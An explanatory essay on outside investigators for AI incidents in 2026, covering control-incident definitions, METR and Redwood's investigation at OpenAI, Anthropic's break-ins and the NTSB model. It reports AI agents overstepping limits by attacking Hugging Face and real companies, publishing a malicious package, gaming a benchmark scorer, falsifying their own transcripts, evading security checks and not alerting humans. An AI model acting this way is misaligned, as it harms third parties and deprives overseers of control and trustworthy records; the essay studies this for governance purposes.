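# Third-party AI incident response organisations: what they do, how to keep them independent and how to design them

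## What outside incident responders do

A third-party AI incident response organisation, or outside responder, is a body separate from the company involved that helps contain, investigate or learn from an event in which an AI system caused harm or overstepped its limits. Aviation, computer security and nuclear power have had comparable bodies for decades, but the role is new in AI. In 2026 a few research nonprofits and government institutes filled parts of it, alongside the lawyers and security contractors that companies hire in any crisis.

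A small case from that summer suggests who might need an outside responder. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was running a test in which a model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about this until Anthropic notified them in October, more than eleven weeks later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been labelled as spam and never passed on to an officer.

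The tip didn't get through, so nothing came of it. If it had, a detective might have lost days to it, and a family might have heard that there was a new witness. The police needed to know which tip was false and whether there were more. Anthropic's engineers needed to know why a test had reached a live form and how many other runs had done something similar. The owners of the other randomly selected pages had the same interest as the police, but even less chance of finding out for themselves.

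### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour, failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set by the people responsible for the system. The term covers events as different as a fraudster using a face-swapping tool to get past a bank's identity check and a camera system mistaking the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but easily could have.

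Much of the worry in 2026 was about a narrower class, for which three US agencies supplied a definition in October: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide, "super intelligence" is the government's current term for advanced AI. A control incident, under the guide, has these elements:

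- One or more AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own, do something significant.
- Nobody instructed them to do it, neither the operator nor an attacker.
- The action compromises a policy, control or security measure with which the operator meant to fix the scope of the task or keep humans in charge. The policy may be explicit or implicit.

A control incident need not harm anyone outside the company. If a stranger hijacks an agent by planting text on a web page (a prompt injection), the agencies count the agent's resulting actions as instructed, so the second element excludes them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately built-in back door.

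A second episode that Anthropic disclosed in October fits the definition well. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the commentator Hoefer (2026) describes a model whose task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, none of which the department processed. No hacking was involved, but the model had acted outside the environment its operator intended.

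The Philadelphia tip is a harder case. The operator had told the model to perform tasks on whatever page it landed on. Presumably nobody meant that to include police tip forms, and an unwritten limit like this can count because of the word "implicit". It is a matter of judgement whether submitting a form that ended up among the spam was a "significant" action. The three agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring among the areas that need future work.

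In the same guide, a control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The visa case would have been a near miss if a monitor had stopped the agent while the live form was open but before it submitted anything.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. An event is a cybersecurity incident if it targets a computer system or information, and a control incident if an AI system is its source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organisation's servers without authorisation. But an agent can also make unauthorised payments, contact outsiders or move machinery, and then there may be no break-in for a security team to find. The two categories overlap more under NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes violations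 of security and acceptable use policies and could arguably cover many control incidents. After a break-in, investigators ask who got in, how, and what they took. After a control incident, they also have to read the agent's transcript, which records its actions and often its written reasoning, and work out what in its instructions or training led to its behaviour. Few organisations have the skills for both kinds of investigation.

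### Five jobs under one name

People use "incident response" for several different activities. Staff at the Frontier Model Forum tried to separate these in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Forum describes information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. It runs in all directions, depends on trust and is mostly not prompted by a particular event. The Forum's members have had a voluntary information-sharing agreement since March 2025, limited to vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice from a company to a government authority after a specific event, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response is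 the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and under pressure.

The Forum warns that a government can pass a law requiring incident reports and still have nobody able to act on them.

"Incident response" in this sense is still too broad a term for designing an outside body. It groups the contractor who helps cut off an agent right away with the consultant who spends two months working out why it acted as it did, and it leaves little room for checking six months later whether the fix is still working. It is easier to think of the work as five separate jobs.

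An outside responder's first task is to receive reports. It has to be reachable, sort urgent reports from trivial ones, and store them safely. Reports can come from the company, victims, researchers or staff. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to open channels for reports from affected third parties. Hoefer notes that the agencies' guide also creates channels through which companies can tell the three agencies about incidents and near misses. None of this would have helped the Philadelphia police much, because they had no reason to suspect that a machine had written to them.

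Someone then has to coordinate the people affected, passing information to whoever must act on it and keeping the accounts consistent. In the October cases, the company did this itself. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names from the public, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

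Coordination gets harder when companies have suppliers in common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests that the same outside partner had built, and each time a misconfiguration had left a supposedly sealed simulation connected to the open internet. Any other customer of that partner would have wanted to know quickly, and a company busy with its own crisis is poorly placed to tell them. The US government rehearsed this kind of cooperation in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for it.

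Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading, for example by ending the agent's run, cutting its network access, or cancelling the passwords and keys it has picked up. The developer controls most of these measures. An outside responder can advise the developer or, perhaps more usefully, help the organisations affected by the incident. An organisation that finds an unknown agent on its servers does not have the developer's logs and may not know which developer to call.

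Once an event is over, or at least under control, responders investigate its causes. This is usually called root cause analysis, and it means tracing the event back to the technical and organisational conditions that produced it. It was the most visible work outsiders did in 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

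Following up on fixes is another of the five tasks. After the Philadelphia disclosure, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. To check whether this worked, someone would have to run the same kinds of tasks on the retrained model, see whether the behaviour had gone or had only changed form, and check again after the next model came out. NIST, NSA and CISA have a practice on verifying and strengthening containment before a company lets its agents resume, but the company does the verifying itself.

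Nobody has yet settled who is responsible to whom for each of these jobs. NIST held a workshop on AI incident management on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities among companies that develop models, companies that deploy them and people who use them as future work.

### Companies, regulators, evaluators and catalogues

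Several other actors turn up around an incident, and a newcomer can easily take one of them for the outside responder.

The company's own team leads the response. The Forum's brief assumes that the affected developer's technical, legal and security staff are in charge and may call in outside counsel, forensic consultants or security contractors. One would expect this assumption from the Forum, since it represents the developers. It is hard to see who else could lead containment, but it is much less obvious that the developer should lead the search for causes.

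A regulator can order a company to do things and penalise it if it does not. Some laws already oblige developers to report the most serious events, and in October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A responder wants the same facts so that it can help the developer. A government agency can also play this role. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026), the country's cyber security agency uses incident reports as the basis for helping the organisations that sent them, and a "limited use obligation" bars the use of voluntarily provided information for regulatory purposes.

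Evaluators test models, often before release, to find out what they can do and how they behave. They are well suited to investigating incidents because they know the models and have the tools. METR does both evaluations and investigations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, and said that some of the money would pay for incident investigations.

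An evaluator can also be part of the incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. The institute published an incident report on 4 August. In October, Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day that an independent report appeared on the institute's website. An investigator from outside both organisations would have been better placed to judge the institute's decision to leave the internet on. A body that both tests models and investigates incidents needs a rule for stepping aside when its own decisions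 are part of the incident.

Public catalogues record incidents after they happen. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began in 2018 because companies had no shared record of what had gone wrong. Its editors decide what to include and how to classify it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) calls the database the world's standard measure of real-world AI harms but acknowledges that the larger plan has stalled. He had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years they mostly have not.

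The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards and uses an AI system to summarise them. The labels matter for totals because not every entry describes a harm. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) covers a laboratory finding about a model under simulated pressure, with no real-world harm.

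METR keeps a smaller and more specialised list. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots each agent incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by what it did to hide this. A responder can use catalogues like these to find out whether an event has happened before, but the people who run them do not normally get access to a company to learn why it happened.

### Arguments for and against an outsider

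A company that investigates itself decides how hard to look and when to stop, and it bears the consequences of whatever it finds. McGregor adds that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to use a detailed, honest account of how a product caused harm in court, so the people who best understand a failure have a reason not to write it down. An outside investigator only partly solves this problem, because a plaintiff can use an outsider's report too.

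Only one case provides good evidence that an outsider's presence changes what a company finds. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of its four break-in cases after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The AI agent that ran the search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while its staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident there, dating from January. METR did not make the discovery, but having to prepare the files for someone else was apparently enough. Anthropic then ran a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. Probably no outsider in 2026 could have done a search of that size without the company's own systems.

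Outside responders can also look for lessons that no single company can see. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others all reported that summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Each company could study its own escapes, but checking whether they had a common cause requires files from several companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has listed 44 incidents involving agents from major developers and proposes that independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones, with access to the models and the training data.

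People in the field seem to agree that information sharing is needed. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked possible investments in AI security. They ranked information and incident sharing second for importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, and frameworks for incident response third for cost-effectiveness. The study is a survey of opinion, and several of its authors work for Irregular, a private firm that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. They disclose that Irregular could profit from some of the recommendations. For that reason, RAND, the research institute that co-produced the study, had outside reviewers check the recommendations.

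The argument from public trust is weaker. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticise Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Their criticism shows impatience with a company that reports on itself late, but not that people would believe an outsider. Johnson notes that critics already fault Anthropic and OpenAI for relying on a small circle of little-known nonprofits, including METR and Redwood Research, when established incident response firms exist. A partial defence is that a firm good at tracing intruders may never have had to work out why a language model ignored an instruction. But the critics have a point about how investigators are chosen, because if the company picks the investigator, the public has to trust its choice.

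The most obvious objection to outside responders is that they are slow to start. They need a contract, accounts and an explanation of how the systems fit together, and an agent that is copying itself across servers can keep spreading in the meantime. They also know less than the developer's own staff. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read. An investigator who works from a selection of transcripts depends on whoever chose them.

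Secrets can also leak from an outside responder. Transcripts of a break-in may contain a working method of attack and the name of the victim. METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later somebody systematically probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes no sensitive information leaked either time. A responder that held unreleased models or unpatched flaws from several developers would be a more attractive target than METR was then.

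These objections are strongest for containment, when minutes count and the developer has the controls. They are weaker for an investigation that takes weeks, and barely apply to a check of the fixes months later. The conflict of interest roughly grows over the same period, because the company has the strongest reasons to consider the matter closed by the time the fixes are checked. On these arguments, a new outside body should start with causes and follow-up, and offer help with containment mainly to victims who have no security team of their own. The division of labour in late 2026 was only partly like that.

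| Job | Inside the developer | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Inbound channels for staff and affected third parties | Government agencies, such as NIST, NSA and CISA in the US |
| Coordinating those affected | Legal and security staff, who notify victims directly | Government cyber agencies, such as CISA |
| Helping with containment | Technical and security teams, in the lead | Hired security contractors; cyber agencies that assist victims, as in Australia |
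| Investigating causes | Safety researchers and security staff | Research nonprofits such as METR; government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute |
| Following up on fixes | The teams that retrain the model and repair the test environment | Independent auditors, where the developer brings them in |

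## The 2026 investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is probably the most detailed public example of outsiders investigating an AI incident. Their report came out on 26 August, and two weeks later Anthropic announced that METR would also investigate break-ins by Anthropic's models. In both cases the company decided whom to let in and what they could see. In the OpenAI case, readers can trace quite closely how those decisions affected the findings.

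### How a hacking test became a real attack

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and OpenAI had not assigned its agents any work on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

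The tasks for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs were broken, so no agent could get the flag through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in an internal store of software packages that they all used. On the evening of 8 July one agent posted a request for help there, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing messages in the store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July.

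The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check this. Hundreds of agents spent days on schemes to fool the expected check, and their search for information about it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

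| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| From May | OpenAI's agents use unauthorised message boards during training |
| 26 June | An agent gains administrator access to the package store |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic causes an outage; OpenAI pauses some tests and switches to a fresh copy of the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart and launches the ExploitGym runs |
| 8 July | An agent starts the main message board |
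| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers; about 700 take part in the attack |
| 12 July | A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 13–19 July | Agents compromise more of OpenAI's own systems |
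| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI had a warning a week before the attack. After the outage on 4 July, its staff opened a security investigation, dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the package store, erasing the messages on it. They then restarted the tests, and less than a day after the first new runs began, agents were leaving each other messages again.

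### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI set the period they could examine. It said the period began on 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access that day, and ended on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. In practice, nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

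The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

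Six of these questions resemble ones that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this type. OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The agreement left out all of these additional questions, so the investigators could look for a cause in the benchmark but not in how OpenAI had trained its models.

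Everything else was out of scope too, including the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its internal investigation and planned fixes. None of the seven questions covered the decision to restart on 7 July, although it fell within the agreed dates.

The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, in line with METR's policy for such assessments, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could process text, from 40 million tokens (word fragments) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

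The investigators also had no access to the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, which OpenAI called its "highly persistent internal model". The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and it told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it made it much harder to work out why the agents acted as they did. The investigators could study only what the agents had already done and written. With a working copy, they could have replayed a run from a chosen point, changed one detail and checked whether the model still did the same thing.

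### What each visit added

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board, containing some 150,000 entries. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and then, late on the final day, the whole board, which had 1.2 million entries because the agents had cut large files into small pieces. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not reach confident conclusions. They didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts or how much was missing.

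The investigation could easily have ended there. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a much broader set of data, but they presented it as optional. To save time, they were willing to go ahead with the data they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the broader data would take substantial extra time to put together, but it invited them back to spend longer on the existing data and ask questions about it.

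On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators decoded many of the shared files, worked out roughly when each action had taken place and began to match messages on the board with the agents that had written them. This also let them check whether the transcripts were complete, by picking messages at random and looking for their authors in the transcripts. OpenAI had selected the transcripts, about 285 by then, by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. The check suggested that they covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale and put the share at about 30 per cent.

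This result seems to have changed OpenAI's mind about the broader data. The company collected another 1,196 transcripts through a simple search for agents that had used the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300, and invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August. The investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. From this and other checks, they concluded that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

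The third and last visit changed the report a great deal, supplying the data for all the graphs in the published version and most of the analysis. The investigators learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. This became one of the three main findings. The investigators could now also put the agents' large joint projects in order, and they discovered that a label they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

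The two days that OpenAI first offered would therefore have produced a much poorer report, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known what was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back. But they had no right to return, and a company that disliked the first draft could have ended the investigation there.

### What the investigators found

Although the agents had met by accident, they agreed on ways to address each other, divided up tasks and set rules to stop one another from damaging shared tools. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of completing their task, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues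 believe that this let the group reach some goals that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that the investigators were tracking on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face once it took off. The investigators had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and classify their motives, of which an agent could have several. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators did not have time to check this classification carefully, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The most common motives do fit the rest of the evidence, in particular the many messages about how the scorer might work.

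The agents generally knew that they were out of bounds. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. None tried to tell a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. The evidence about what the agents knew is somewhat weaker, because the systematic check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

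The investigators found mixed evidence of concealment. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained commands or results that an agent had deliberately falsified. The cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. Where agents explained themselves, their aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they very seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. They wrote much more often about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. The falsification made the investigation harder because the falsified records were also the investigators' evidence. The investigators looked for subtler falsification and found none, but they acknowledge that they could have missed it.

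Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the benchmark had contributed. Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way to cheat, and tasks about software flaws led them to the package store, where they found each other. This doesn't explain why they cooperated so readily once they had found each other. One OpenAI researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They might therefore have treated a stranger's request on the board as a normal instruction. The investigators could not follow this up because the role of training was out of scope.

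### OpenAI's influence on the text

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The two sides tried to word the report so that readers could tell where something was missing. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except in the places marked. The marked removals include details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model, the size of some agents' budgets, and how often certain systems restarted.

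OpenAI also allowed the public report to include only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Paraphrasing still loses information, because judging whether an agent was being deceptive or merely confused can depend on its exact words.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts more generally, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Readers can see the redactions, but not where the investigators made these other changes or how the passages read before. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they felt pressure, because METR needs good relations with AI companies and they worried that a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that such concerns "impacted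 judgment calls" during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions, but that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

On the same day, OpenAI published its own post-mortem, which drew partly on the outside investigation. In it, OpenAI said it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at catching such behaviour. The investigators did not see the post-mortem before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. The same is true of OpenAI's talk in early August at Black Hat, a security conference, about the message boards in training and the later compromise of its own systems. So the public has an outside account of the attack on Hugging Face, but has to rely on OpenAI for what happened before and after it.

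### Was it independent?

Critics mostly objected to the terms of the investigation, and were less critical of the investigators' work. Some argued that a report is not independent if the company under investigation can cut material from it and can decline to invite the same people next time. They thought OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to one. Others thought the scope left out the most alarming part, in which agents gained control over some of OpenAI's own systems. They also disliked that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, since agents running on that model had taken part in the attack.

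The harshest criticism was that the investigators should have asked for records from before the period they could examine and, if OpenAI refused, publicly withdrawn. In one transcript they saw from 26 June, an agent comes across a message board that other agents are already using, so the practice had begun before that period.

Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them access while its own investigation was still under way, provided over a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and answered their questions during a very busy period. They published the terms, which made the limits clear, and also said openly that the causes of the behaviour were outside their scope.

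I doubt a withdrawal would have served the public better in this case, given what the report contains.

The report contains much that embarrasses OpenAI, such as the number of agents involved and their failure to alert anyone. Without the investigators, readers would have had only the company's version. But this defence would justify almost any terms of access, since some access is nearly always better than none, and an organisation that always reasons this way cannot bargain for better terms. The report is strong evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, weaker evidence about why they did it, and almost no evidence about how well OpenAI handled the incident.

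### The break-ins at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July and halted all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside partner that had built the tests. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

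As in ExploitGym, the model in these tests had to break into a simulated target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did this in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised at some point in each run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

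Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

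Anthropic's explanation of these events changed over six weeks. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic still blamed its operational security, but also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

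The new explanation came largely from experiments of a kind that nobody could run on OpenAI's research model. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence in front of them. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July Anthropic had cited its research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but that decision looked less reassuring after the reruns, because the model carried on in most of them.

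Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but its first account was more convenient for a company that sells the models, and that account reached the press before the correction. In its later analysis, Anthropic looked through its training for the origin of the biased reasoning but found no definitive root cause. It has also not studied the fourth incident as closely as the others.

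### What METR agreed to do at Anthropic

Anthropic first mentioned a METR review in its July announcement, while the two were still discussing it. The plan then included giving METR all the transcripts and letting it run the relevant models. By 9 September they had signed an agreement that covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

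| | Investigation at OpenAI | Investigation at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the incident window |
| Models | No access to the main model | Ability to run the relevant models, as planned in July |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
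| Report | 26 August 2026 | Status unclear in early December 2026 |

On paper, these terms remove several of the limits that hampered the work at OpenAI. The wider choice of transcripts matters most, because it would let METR investigate whether the four incidents are part of a larger pattern. The terms also allow for more time, but only if Anthropic agrees.

Control over publication matters as well as access, as the drafting at OpenAI showed. For separate work that METR published in October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose this and say that Anthropic made no redactions. They expect different terms in future. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes a broader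 arrangement from the same month, under which METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. It is unclear whether METR has finished the work, has extended it or is still negotiating over a text. Its other publications on Anthropic from that autumn deal with different questions. They include a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November (METR, 2026), and an assessment, published a few days earlier, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

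## How the US transport accident board investigates

People who want an official investigator for AI most often propose the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as the model. The NTSB is an independent US federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and the more serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes to prevent another. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967. It doesn't need an invitation to investigate, whereas the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could do so only because OpenAI let them in.

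### From the first call to the final vote

An airline must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident, and the agency's managers decide whether to send investigators. For a major accident, they send a "go team" under an investigator-in-charge. The NTSB (2024) tells companies to expect a command post near the site, usually in a hotel, and an opening meeting at which the agency names the outside organisations that will help, called parties. Each NTSB investigator then heads a working group in one field, such as engines or air traffic control, and the parties supply most of the other members. The groups report their progress every evening in meetings that the parties' lawyers and press officers may not attend.

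NTSB regulations require the operator to preserve the wreckage and recorders until the agency takes custody. After that, nobody may touch them without the agency's permission. The flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder go to the NTSB's own laboratory in Washington, so investigators don't depend on the airline for the contents of the recordings. In 2025 the laboratory read out 529 recorders and other electronic devices.

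Each group then writes a report containing only facts. The parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB places it in a public file called the docket. The agency sometimes also holds a hearing, where witnesses testify under oath and NTSB staff and the parties can question them.

After that, only NTSB staff analyse the evidence and draft the final report. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the parties may submit proposed findings and recommendations, but that these also go into the public docket. Readers can therefore compare the conclusions a manufacturer proposed with those the agency reached.

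In major cases, board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. The board has five seats, and the president nominates its members, subject to Senate confirmation. Most cases do not go to a board vote. In 2025 the board adopted 18 reports itself and left 1,418 to the directors of the agency's offices. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for an investigation. If investigators find a danger that needs immediate action, the agency can issue urgent recommendations early, and it issued 14 of these in 2025.

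After the report is published, staff keep in touch with whoever received each recommendation, record the response and rate it as acceptable or unacceptable.

### Powers and limits

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes the rules for aviation and runs air traffic control, so an accident can expose the FAA's mistakes. In 1974 Congress moved the NTSB out of the department, reasoning that an accident investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency.

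Section 1113 of title 49 of the US Code lets the NTSB subpoena witnesses and evidence, and section 1134 lets its staff enter an accident site and inspect a company's records and facilities. The investigators at OpenAI had no comparable powers.

Section 1154(b) bars lawyers from using any part of the board's report in a suit for damages. This covers the board's conclusions but not the factual reports, which the NTSB's regulations allow in court. A bereaved family can therefore use the facts that investigators collected but has to find its own expert to argue about the cause. This partly answers McGregor's worry that a plaintiff will get hold of an honest account of a failure, but a company still has good reason to fight over the facts.

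The NTSB does not assign blame or investigate crimes. If an event turns out to be a criminal act, the FBI or the local police lead the investigation. If an AI agent hacked a company without being told to, it would be hard to say whether that was an accident or a crime.

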